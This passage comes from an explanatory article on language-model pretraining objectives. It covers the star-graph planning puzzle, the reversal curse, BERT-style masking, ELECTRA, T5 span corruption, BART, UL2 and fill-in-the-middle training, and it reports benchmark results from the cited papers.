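In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the models had to match the first and last nodes of every arm before answering, which involves no choice between arms. They succeeded in only 4 of 80 trials. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in following a chain of arrows internally than in planning. None of his fixes worked well on larger graphs, so he has shown that next-token training can learn the task, but not that it does so efficiently.

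More recent work mostly keeps the puzzle and changes the training. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success from predicting several tokens at once, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gets close to 100% by also predicting the network's own next internal state. Another solution is to train a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, so that it can write out the backwards path first.

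This puzzle is very different from ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models trained on novels might never learn to plan a plot twist, but they didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects everyday text generation. Natural text contains problems of every length and difficulty, and Frydenlund's models needed that variety. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), also cites evidence that transformers trained only to predict the next token represent units longer than a token and plan ahead internally. The star graph is therefore good evidence that a shortcut can use up the training signal, but only weak evidence that large models cannot plan.

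### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

The second hard case, which involves no planning, comes from *The Reversal Curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty facts always appeared with the description first and another 30 always with the name first, each in 30 different phrasings.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
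|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Larger models did no better in reverse, and including other facts in both orders didn't help. But a model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct name when the prompt gave the description, using facts whose training text put the name first. It was no higher than the probability of a random name from the dataset. This measurement doesn't involve generating text, so the failure comes from training, and a better way of picking tokens from the model's probabilities would not fix it.

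The form of the loss may explain this. If A comes before B in every training sentence, the loss contains −ln p(B | A) but no term for p(A | B). In principle, Bayes' rule could recover p(A | B) from the model's other probabilities, but the network doesn't perform that calculation when its prompt starts with B. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it makes B more likely after A, while nothing in the loss rewards storing information about A with B.

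In the star-graph task, a model would have to choose the right arm to reach the lowest possible loss on new graphs, but training doesn't produce such a model. With reversed facts, a model could match its training text perfectly and still assign any probability to A after B.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the next-token prediction objective has no built-in direction. Models trained on reversed text learn about as well as ordinary ones. Shannon found something similar in 1951 when his subject guessed letters backwards and got 66 of 101 first guesses right, compared with 70 forwards. He also showed that the underlying entropy is identical in both directions. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", arises because the training text presents each fact in one order. A model trained only on reversed text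 would presumably have the same problem in the other direction.

Developers can therefore address the problem through the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the fine-tuning data of an ordinary one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%. Training a model to predict tokens in any order also helps. But according to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), even such models need training examples in which they have to predict A, and they seem to store the two directions separately.

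The curse's effect on real facts is harder to measure, because common facts appear in both orders somewhere on the internet. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. The test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, which favours the celebrity-to-parent direction, but the base versions of Llama showed the same pattern.

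The gap is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in the order of the original passage and in reverse. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones without reasoning first. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

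The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish that, because when the right name is among the options, a model can start from the name and check whether the description fits, which uses only the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason about the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' dataset. When the reasoning works, the model recalls a candidate name's description and stops if it matches the question. Accuracy improved but stayed below the model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt, partly because its checks of its own recall were unreliable.

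## Predicting masked words from both sides

ELMo's two halves make their predictions separately, each using the words on only one side. A transformer that used both sides at every position could copy the answer instead of predicting it. With several layers of bidirectional attention, information about "are" spreads to its neighbours in one layer and returns to the position of "are" in the next. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *BERT* by removing the word to be predicted from the input. Their model, BERT, predicts hidden words from the visible words around them, an objective called masked-word prediction or masked language modelling.

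The exercise is much older than the model. In 1953 Wilson Taylor, a communications student, replaced every fifth word of a passage with a blank and counted how many blanks readers filled in correctly. He called this the cloze procedure. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, explains that he wanted to measure how hard a text is to read. The standard formulas, which relied on features such as sentence length, rated passages by James Joyce and Gertrude Stein as easy, but Taylor's readers struggled with them.

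### The 80/10/10 rule

For each training text, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the original token at every chosen position, including the unchanged ones. If M is the set of chosen positions and x̃ is the altered text,

loss = −Σ ln p(original token at i | x̃), summing over the positions i in M

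Training averages this loss over many texts and many random choices of M. In a text of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, about 77 positions count towards the loss. Roughly 61 of them hold mask symbols, 8 hold random tokens and 8 keep their original tokens.

The 80/10/10 rule is needed because the mask symbol never appears when people use the model. A network trained to predict only at mask symbols might produce poor vectors for ordinary words, which downstream tasks need. Under the rule, any ordinary word might be a target and might be wrong, so the network has to infer from context what belongs at every position. The unchanged tokens also push each vector towards the word actually there. Random tokens make up only 1.5% of the text, too few to do much damage.

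The rule turns out not to matter much, though the reasoning behind it is sensible. Devlin and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models pretrained with the rule scored 84.2, and those pretrained with mask symbols alone scored 84.3. The rule helped more when they froze BERT and used its vectors as fixed inputs, as with ELMo, where it raised the score for finding names in text from 94.0 to 94.9. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) later found the rule slightly harmful on most fine-tuned tasks and recommended using only mask symbols.

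### What "are" reveals about "keys"

Suppose the program masks "keys" in the example sentence:

The ___ to the cabinet are on the table

A left-to-right model can use only "The" to predict this word. In the earlier table it gave "keys" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. BERT can also use the words that follow. "To the cabinet" suggests something that belongs to a cabinet, "on the table" suggests something small, and "are" shows that the word is plural. If BERT gives "keys" a probability of 0.40, "doors" 0.10 and "key" 0.01, its loss is 0.92. If the verb were "is", a good model would give "key" a higher probability than "keys".

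Next-token prediction uses the link between "keys" and "are" when it predicts "are" from "keys". But with causal attention, the vector at "keys" can never reflect the verb that follows, which hurts performance on downstream tasks that need a good vector for every word.

Devlin and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same text, once with left-to-right prediction and once with masked prediction. On SQuAD, where a model marks the answer to a question in a passage, the left-to-right version scored 77.8 and the masked version 87.9. Adding an LSTM that read the passage in both directions during fine-tuning raised the left-to-right score to 84.9, so part of the gap arose because the left-to-right model lacked access to later words when it was used. The scores on MNLI were closer, at 82.1 for left-to-right and 83.9 for masked. The full-size BERT, with 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1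 on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1. A larger comparison of left-to-right and masked prediction followed in 2025.

### Fewer predictions per text

BERT is scored on about 77 positions in a 512-token text, while a next-token model is scored on nearly all 512 for similar computation. Devlin and colleagues found that the masked model took slightly longer to converge, but its MNLI accuracy overtook the left-to-right model's almost immediately.

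The original software also reused its masks, cycling through ten masked versions of each text over 40 passes. A given token had a 0.85^10 chance of never being a target, so about 20% of the corpus was never predicted. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a careful retraining of BERT, drew new masks on each pass, which cuts this share to about 0.2%. Scores barely changed, rising from 78.3 to 78.7 on SQuAD 2.0, a version with some unanswerable questions, and falling from 84.3 to 84.0 on MNLI. Leaving some tokens unpredicted seems to matter little by itself, though later experiments showed that making more predictions in total does help.

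### "New Francisco"

BERT's predictions for different masked positions ignore one another. Suppose that "She flew to" continues with "New York" and "San Francisco" equally often, and the program masks both words of the city. The best prediction for the first blank is "New" 0.5 and "San" 0.5, and for the second it is "York" 0.5 and "Francisco" 0.5. Multiplying them gives:

| | York | Francisco |
|---|---|---|
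| New | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| San | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability goes to cities that don't exist. More training cannot help, because each separate prediction is already as good as it can be. The loss for the two words is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, whereas predicting the second word given the first would reduce the total to 0.69. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which separate predictions make "Harry Wars" more likely than "Harry Potter".

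The same thing happens in "The ___ to the cabinet ___ on the table". BERT can give sensible probabilities to "key" and "keys", and to "is" and "are", but it cannot make the two choices match.

This does little harm in BERT's usual role, because at a 15% masking rate most masked words have visible neighbours, and a fine-tuned classifier has no masks to fill. The problem becomes serious when a model has to write text. Masked diffusion, which trains at every masking rate, reduces the problem by filling in the blanks over several steps.

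### Predictions that contradict each other

Even when BERT predicts one word at a time, its predictions can be inconsistent with each other. One way to calculate the probability of a two-word text is to take the probability of the second word while both are hidden and multiply it by the probability of the first word given the second. Another is to do the same in the opposite order. Both should give the same answer, but in an invented example from *CONTESTS* (2024), one gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

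Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why this can happen by counting. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L texts of length L. A joint distribution over them has V^L − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. A next-token model specifies exactly that many, so it cannot contradict itself. A model that predicts each token from all the others specifies

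L × (V^L − V^(L−1))

Three probabilities determine the joint distribution over two-word texts with a two-word vocabulary, but the masked model specifies four. For a nine-token sentence and BERT's vocabulary of 30,000, the masked model specifies almost nine times as many probabilities as are needed to determine the joint distribution.

A masked model that matched its corpus perfectly would make consistent predictions, because they would all reflect the same underlying frequencies. A real network only approximates each prediction, so they can conflict. Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa with sets of phrases such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Eight probabilities link the words in each set, and seven of them determine the eighth. Over 7,431 such sets, the eighth probability calculated from the other seven typically differed from RoBERTa's own prediction by a factor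 of about 2.2.

*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) therefore says that masked models "are not language models per se". It also adjusts pairs of predictions until they nearly fit a single distribution, which sometimes improves the individual predictions too.

### Scoring a whole sentence anyway

People still want to compare sentences with BERT, for example to check whether it prefers "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to the version with "is". *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) studies a common workaround called pseudo-likelihood. A program masks the first token, records the log-probability of the right answer, restores it, masks the next one, and so on:

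pseudo-log-likelihood = Σ ln p(token i | all the other tokens)

The nine-token example takes nine passes through the network. BERT's scores of this kind matched or beat those of GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on more text. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) also converts the average score into a "pseudo-perplexity", by analogy with ordinary perplexity.

Pseudo-likelihood avoids the independence problem by hiding one token at a time, but it doesn't reconcile contradictory predictions, and its result is not a probability. In the flight example, each word of "San Francisco" is certain given the other, so the pair scores zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. "New York" gets the same score, so the two probabilities would add up to 2.

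Words that split into several tokens cause a similar distortion. If a tokeniser divided "cabinet" into "cab" and "inet", each piece would be easy to guess from the other, and a rare word could look more probable than a common one. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the original method inflates scores for such words. They mask the target token and any later pieces of the same word, which works better than the original method or masking the whole word.

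### Dropping next-sentence prediction

BERT's second training task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. Each input joined two passages, and half the time the second was a random passage from elsewhere in the corpus. Devlin and colleagues thought this would teach the model how sentences relate to each other. When they removed the task, accuracy at judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question fell from 88.4% to 84.9%.

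Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their RoBERTa experiments. With next-sentence prediction, their model scored 78.7 on SQuAD 2.0, 84.0 on MNLI and 64.2 on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China. Without it, and with each input drawn from a single document, the scores were 79.7, 84.7 and 65.6. They suspect the earlier experiment removed the loss but kept the paired inputs, in which case half the inputs would still have joined two unrelated passages.

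Next-sentence prediction was probably too easy to teach much, since BERT got 97% to 98% of the examples right. According to *The Objective Wars*, the paper introducing ALBERT, a later model, pointed out that a random passage is usually about another topic, and that masked-word prediction already teaches a model to recognise topics. ALBERT instead has to tell whether two consecutive passages are in the right order.

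RoBERTa otherwise kept BERT's objective and trained it for longer. These results are for models of the larger size:

| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |

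The largest gain came without adding new text, though several training settings changed at once. BERT was badly undertrained, so early claims that a new objective had beaten it are hard to interpret.

### Which words to mask

BERT masked tokens without regard to word boundaries, so it could hide one piece of a word and leave the rest visible. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces together. Some phrases pose the same problem. In "___ Kong", the model can predict "Hong" without using the rest of the sentence. Span masking therefore hides runs of neighbouring tokens. PMI masking hides whole phrases that have high pointwise mutual information, the measure behind word2vec's table.

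SpanBERT, which used span masking, scored 88.7 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 81.8 for the original BERT, but it also used nearly four times as much computation. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary BERT with about the same computation as SpanBERT and got 87.5. The training corpora differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but most of SpanBERT's gain seems to have come from more training.

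Wettig and colleagues found that masking more tokens is a simpler way to hide whole phrases. Random masking at a 40% rate was eight times as likely to cover an entire high-PMI phrase as random masking at 15%, and about as likely as PMI masking at 15%. When each method used its best masking rate, random masking did as well as the more elaborate methods or better.

### How many words to mask

The 15% rate was a judgement call. Too much masking leaves too little context, and too little wastes computation. Wettig and colleagues trained models of three sizes at rates from 15% to 50%. The best rate was 15% for the smallest (51 million parameters), 20% for the middle size (124 million) and 40% for the largest (354 million). They then tried 80% on the largest:

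| Masking rate | Perplexity | MNLI | SQuAD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 84.2 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 69.4 | 84.5 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 1,141.4 | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| No pretraining | – | 61.5 | 10.8 |

At 80%, the model had almost no chance of recovering the text, yet it learned most of what the downstream tasks required.

Raising the masking rate removes context but also adds predictions. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues fixed the share of tokens to predict at 40% and varied how many were hidden at a time, by running each text through the model repeatedly with different masks. Hiding fewer tokens at a time improved MNLI accuracy, from 84.5 with 40% hidden to 85.7 with 20% and 86.9 with 5%. Making fewer predictions reduced it, from 84.5 to 83.7 when 40% of tokens were hidden but only 20% were predicted. However, the 5% version takes eight times as long to train, so it isn't practical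 for a short run.

This suggests that the advantage of high masking rates should disappear in a long enough run, and on classification it does. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained models on one to five trillion tokens, with more tokens for lower rates, until their downstream scores stopped improving. Lower rates were then better for classification at every size, including 1.3 billion parameters. For search, which they measured with a benchmark called BEIR, higher rates were better. Their 150-million-parameter model scored as follows:

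| Masking rate | 6% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 5% and 50% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (GLUE) | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Search (BEIR) | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.1 |

The reason for the search result is unclear. Models trained at high masking rates spread their vectors over more dimensions, but forcing this spread at a 6% rate gave only part of the benefit and lowered the GLUE score. The mixed version in the last column uses a separate output layer for each rate. With a shared layer, its scores were 88.9 and 44.7.

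### Spotting the replaced word

Clark and colleagues addressed the shortage of predictions by changing the training task to replaced-token detection. A small masked model, called the generator, fills in the hidden words with its own guesses. The main model, ELECTRA, then predicts whether each token in the resulting text is the original.

Suppose the program hides "keys" and "table", and the generator guesses "doors" and "table":

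The doors to the cabinet are on the table

"Table" happens to be right, so it counts as original, and "doors" is the only replacement. It fits the grammar, and the main clue against it is that doors are rarely on tables. If D is the probability ELECTRA gives to a token being original,

loss = −Σ ln D (over the original tokens) − Σ ln(1 − D) (over the replaced ones)

If D = 0.60 for "doors", that token adds 0.92 to the loss, and if D = 0.95 for "are", that token adds 0.05. The loss includes all nine positions. The two networks train together, but the generator learns by ordinary masked-word prediction and gets no reward for fooling ELECTRA. Developers discard the generator after pretraining. Generators a quarter to half the size of ELECTRA worked best. Stronger ones may have made the task too hard.

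ELECTRA resembles word2vec's negative sampling, but uses a transformer instead of averaged word vectors and plausible fake words instead of random ones. It shares the drawback of giving no probability for what the right word would be.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether scoring every position was really the reason for the improvement, by changing one part of the method at a time:

| Training task | Positions scored | GLUE |
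|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15% | 82.2 |
| Predict the original word, with generator guesses in place of masks | 15% | 82.4 |
| Detect replacements | 15% | 82.4 |
| Predict the original word, with generator guesses in place of masks | All | 84.3 |
| Detect replacements (ELECTRA) | All | 85.0 |

Nearly all of ELECTRA's gain came from computing the loss on every token. Removing the mask symbol made almost no difference, nor did training the model to detect replacements at only 15% of positions. A large ELECTRA matched RoBERTa on GLUE with less than a quarter of the computation. A small one, trained on a single graphics processor for four days, scored 79.9, compared with 75.1 for a BERT of the same size trained with the same amount of computation.

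Longer training has since weakened the case for ELECTRA. Park and colleagues found that its advantage over masking was largest when about 15% of tokens were altered, and shrank at much lower rates. Earlier work had also found that replaced-token detection makes encoders worse at search. A developer who can train for a long time at a low masking rate can get classification results similar to ELECTRA's without the loss in search performance.

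### What encoders do now

Masked-word prediction remains the usual way to pretrain encoders, which are still widely used even though chat models have taken over text generation. Encoders turn documents into vectors for search, including the searches that supply chat models with source material. They also classify text, score other models' answers during reinforcement learning, and filter web pages for the pretraining corpora of larger models. A fine-tuned encoder can often match a much bigger decoder on a well-defined task, and it costs far less to run over millions of documents.

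ModernBERT, released in December 2024, updated BERT's design with techniques from large language models. It comes in versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters. *moBERTo* (2026) notes that ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens, sixteen times BERT's limit. *BERTomelo* (2026) reports that ModernBERT beats DeBERTa-V3, a strong older encoder that uses replaced-token detection, on GLUE and processes short texts twice as fast.

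Park and colleagues compared several generations of encoders with at most 200 million parameters, including Ettin, a close relative of ModernBERT, and their own UltraBERT:

| Encoder | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.7 | 36.7 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 39.6 |
| ModernBERT | 88.4 | 42.6 |
| Ettin | 88.9 | 42.4 |
| UltraBERT | 89.5 | 45.2 |

UltraBERT combines the 5% and 50% masking rates and also learns from a larger encoder's predictions. At this size the larger encoder added very little, since the mixed-rate model had already reached 89.4 and 45.1 without it.

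*MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish encoder, reports that ModernBERT's design has also become the usual starting point for encoders in other languages. moBERTo and BERTomelo are Portuguese encoders, and mmBERT covers more than 1,800 languages. Some recent projects depart from pure masking. A few train encoders to predict vectors instead of words, while MoganBert-TR starts with next-token prediction, then switches to masked words. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from a similar switch when developers continue training an existing encoder on new text.

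## Rebuilding missing passages

BERT needs one mask symbol for every missing token, and it fills in each one separately. A model with a decoder can avoid both restrictions by writing the missing text from left to right. Both methods are forms of denoising, in which a program damages a text and the model learns to restore it. BERT's masked-word prediction is the simplest form.

### Span corruption

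The best-known version for decoders is span corruption. Google's T5 model used it, as Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. A program removes about 15% of the tokens and puts a single numbered marker in place of each run of missing tokens. An encoder reads the damaged text, and a decoder writes the missing runs in order, each after its marker. If the program removes "keys to" and "are" from the example sentence, the training pair is

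Input: The (gap 1) the cabinet (gap 2) on the table

Output: (gap 1) keys to (gap 2) are (gap 3)

The final marker shows that nothing else is missing. The loss is ordinary next-token cross-entropy over the output:

loss = −Σ ln p(output token t | damaged text, earlier output tokens)

Each of the decoder's predictions depends on the tokens it has already generated, so it avoids BERT's "New Francisco" problem. In the keys sentence, "keys" is already in the decoder's context when it predicts the verb. The decoder also has to predict how long each gap is, because a marker can stand for any number of tokens.

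Span corruption also takes less compute than training the decoder to rewrite the whole text. If the 77 or so missing tokens of a 512-token text come in runs of three, there are about 26 gaps, so the encoder reads about 461 tokens and the decoder writes about 104 instead of all 512.

### How little the details mattered

Raffel and colleagues compared many objectives using encoder-decoders with about 220 million parameters. They pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, then fine-tuned it on each task. They trained the baseline ten times to measure how much scores varied by chance. The standard deviation was 0.24 points on GLUE, 0.34 on SQuAD and 0.42 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

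| Pretraining task | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 50.3 | 53.0 |
| Put shuffled tokens back in order | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Continue a text from a random point | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| Rewrite a whole text with BERT-style damage | 83.0 | 80.7 | 69.9 |
| Write only the missing tokens, 15% picked one by one (baseline) | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| The same, with 50% missing | 81.3 | 79.8 | 70.3 |
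| 15% missing, in runs averaging 3 tokens | 83.5 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| 15% missing, in runs averaging 10 tokens | 82.9 | 81.8 | 70.4 |

Most differences between denoising methods are small. Removing 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave GLUE scores within half a point of one another. Removing runs of three tokens beat the baseline by about a point on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a gain probably too large to be chance, but by only 0.2 on GLUE. Raffel and colleagues concluded that developers should choose among these methods mainly by how much computation they take.

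One variant deleted tokens without leaving a marker. It raised the GLUE score to 84.4, largely because the score on one test, judging whether sentences are grammatical, rose from 53.8 to 60.0. Noticing missing words is good practice for that test. The same variant's SuperGLUE score dropped to 68.7.

Models pretrained by denoising had a clearer lead over those pretrained to continue a text, scoring 2.6 points higher on GLUE and 6 points higher on SuperGLUE. But these are scores after fine-tuning, mostly on tasks with short answers, and later comparisons across architectures had more mixed results.

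### BART's five kinds of damage

*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained the decoder to reconstruct the whole original text, which allows a program to damage the input in any way. The paper tested five kinds of damage on models of the same size. XSum tests how well a model summarises news articles, and lower perplexity is better.

| Damage | Example | SQuAD 1.1 | MNLI | XSum perplexity |
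|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask single tokens | The keys to the ___ are on the table | 90.4 | 84.1 | 7.08 |
| Delete tokens | The keys to the are on the table | 90.4 | 84.1 | 6.90 |
| Replace each run with one mask | The keys ___ are on the table | 90.8 | 84.0 | 6.61 |
| Shuffle sentences | (needs several sentences) | 85.4 | 81.5 | 10.93 |
| Start the document at a random token | are on the table The keys to the cabinet | 77.2 | 75.3 | 17.14 |
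| None (next-token prediction, decoder only) | – | 76.7 | 80.1 | 7.00 |

Reordering by itself did badly here, as it did in the T5 experiments, probably because every word is still in the input and the model can copy most of its answer. Replacing runs of text was the most consistent method.

Next-token prediction came last on SQuAD but first on ELI5, in which models write long answers to open questions. Its perplexity there was 21.4, compared with 24.3 for replacing runs of text. Lewis and colleagues suggested that BART is less effective when the input only loosely determines the output. They treated ELI5 as an outlier, but open-ended writing later became one of the main uses of language models.

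The full-size BART was trained to restore text in which runs covering 30% of tokens had been replaced and the sentences shuffled. Shuffling had clearly helped on only one summarisation dataset, but Lewis and colleagues hoped a larger model would learn more from it. Trained on the same data as RoBERTa, BART roughly matched it on SQuAD and GLUE. It also beat earlier systems on XSum by about 6 points of ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

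### Prefix language modelling

Span corruption leaves a model poorly prepared for ordinary prompts. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model trained only this way was never given an input without markers, and that every output it was trained to produce began with one. The paper's remedy was to train the model further on prefix language modelling, the "continue a text" task in the T5 table.

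A program cuts each text at a random point. The model uses bidirectional attention over the first part, the prefix, and predicts the rest one token at a time. If the prefix has m tokens,

loss = −Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens), summing over t > m

Prefix language modeling predicts each token from those before it, as next-token prediction does, but it leaves the prefix out of the loss and lets prefix tokens attend to one another in both directions. If the prefix is "The keys to the cabinet", the vector for "keys" can reflect "cabinet", which causal attention would prevent. When Raffel and colleagues gave a decoder bidirectional attention over its input, its GLUE score rose from 73.8 to 79.7 and its SQuAD score from 53.8 to 76.9. However, if the prefix is equally likely to end anywhere in the text, about half of the tokens go unpredicted.

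The benefit did not carry over to writing code. In *CodeGen2*, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023) trained one-billion-parameter models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model with a bidirectional prefix solved 6.7% of them on the first attempt, while an ordinary decoder solved 8.0%. The prefix model did better on yes-or-no reading questions after fine-tuning, but much smaller encoders still beat it on comprehension tasks.

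### UL2: mixing the objectives

*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) treats span corruption, prefix language modelling and next-token prediction as versions of one procedure that differ in the average length of a gap, the share of the text that is missing and the number of gaps. Span corruption uses many short gaps. Prefix language modelling uses one gap that runs to the end of the text, and next-token prediction is nearly the same as using one gap that covers the whole text.

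UL2 trains a single model on seven settings of three types:

- short gaps, averaging 3 or 8 tokens, with 15% of the text missing
- continuation, with about the last quarter missing
- extreme damage, with gaps averaging 64 tokens, half of the text missing, or both

A marker at the start of each input shows which type it is, and users can add the same marker to their prompts.

Tay and colleagues report average relative gains for UL2 of 43.6% over a T5-style model and 76.1% over a GPT-style one. These percentages exaggerate the improvement, because much of it came from tasks with a single example in the prompt, where the small models they compared scored close to zero. On one such task, describing a table in words, the GPT-style model scored 0.2 and UL2 scored 6.5, a relative gain of over 3,000%. After fine-tuning, UL2 scored 73.1 on SuperGLUE and the T5-style model 72.0. A much simpler recipe,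 an equal mix of span corruption and next-token prediction, gave part of that gain, scoring 72.5.

On one-example summarisation, the right marker improved UL2's score only slightly, while the wrong one lowered it much more. UL2 scored 13.2 with no marker, 13.5 with the short-gap marker and 8.9 with the extreme one.

When Nijkamp and colleagues tried UL2's mixture on code, the model scored 9 points lower on HumanEval than one trained on next-token prediction. They suspected that it had been trained too little on long continuations, and adding more continuation tasks with shorter prefixes helped. Their final, simpler recipe used span corruption for half of the training sequences and next-token prediction for the other half, with no markers for the type of task.

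Developers can also add UL2's mixture of objectives after a model has finished next-token pretraining. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes U-PaLM, a version of PaLM given brief further training on this mixture.

### Filling in the middle

A programmer often adds code in the middle of a file, where the lines below matter as much as the lines above. A decoder with causal attention can't use the lines below. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this at OpenAI by changing the order of the text and leaving the model alone. A program cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle to the end:

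(prefix) The keys to the (suffix) on the table (middle) cabinet are (end)

The model then trains on this sequence by ordinary next-token prediction. By the time it predicts "cabinet are", the words on both sides are already among the earlier tokens. In terms of the chain rule,

p(text) = p(prefix) × p(suffix | prefix) × p(middle | prefix, suffix)

To use the model, an editor supplies the text before and after the cursor, and the model writes the middle until it produces the end marker. During training, all three parts count towards the loss. Developers rearrange only some of the training documents, often half.

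The position of the cuts affects which gaps a model can fill. Models trained with cuts only at line breaks correctly filled in 58.6% of missing single lines but only 1.5% of randomly chosen stretches of code. Models trained with cuts between any two characters correctly filled in 55.7% and 32.1%, respectively. The small loss on single lines is worth accepting because people often pause in the middle of a word.

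Filling a gap can be harder than continuing a text because the model has to connect its passage to the text after the gap and stop at the right place. A common failure is to write plausible text that never connects. The text after the gap also helps less than the text before it. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, gave a model trained to fill gaps 100 tokens of context from books in its training data. Its perplexity on the missing passage was 27.9 when all the context came before the gap and 60.2 when it all came after.

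### Does it cost anything?

Bavarian and colleagues argue that models can learn to fill gaps without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranged documents. Each model processed 100 billion tokens of either code or ordinary language. Rearranging half of the documents made no visible difference to the loss on normally ordered text or to benchmark scores. In a separate test, rearranging up to 90% of the documents also did no harm, but rearranging all of them did. Their explanation is that cutting a document in three produces three shorter documents, each of which the model still reads from left to right.

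Learning to rebuild missing passages after pretraining took a lot of extra training. Researchers tried 16 ways of fine-tuning a model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens of text in its original order. Only one caught up with a model that had seen rearranged documents from the start, and it took another 50 billion tokens.

Other teams did find that training models to fill gaps made them worse at ordinary code generation. *SantaCoder* (2023) compared two 1.1-billion-parameter models on two sets of programming problems in three languages, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The model trained to fill gaps did worse in all six comparisons, by 2 to 4 points on HumanEval and 1 point on the other set. Nijkamp and colleagues saw a drop of about 1 point on HumanEval, or fewer than two problems. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) reports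 that rearranging 70% of documents hurt ordinary code generation, contrary to the finding that rearranging 90% did no harm.

Von Arx and Dieudonné's comparison used models with one and three billion parameters, trained on about 103 billion tokens of mostly web text. Scores on seven multiple-choice tests differed by less than a point, sometimes in favour of the rearranged training. Both models were close to guessing on four of the tests, so the similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was more revealing. With the rearranged training, it rose from 26.2 to 26.3 for the smaller model and from 25.3 to 27.0 for the larger one.

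Infilling training therefore seems to reduce left-to-right performance slightly. None of these teams found a large reduction at an infilling rate of about 50%, and the training lets a decoder use the text after the cursor, which an ordinary decoder can't do.

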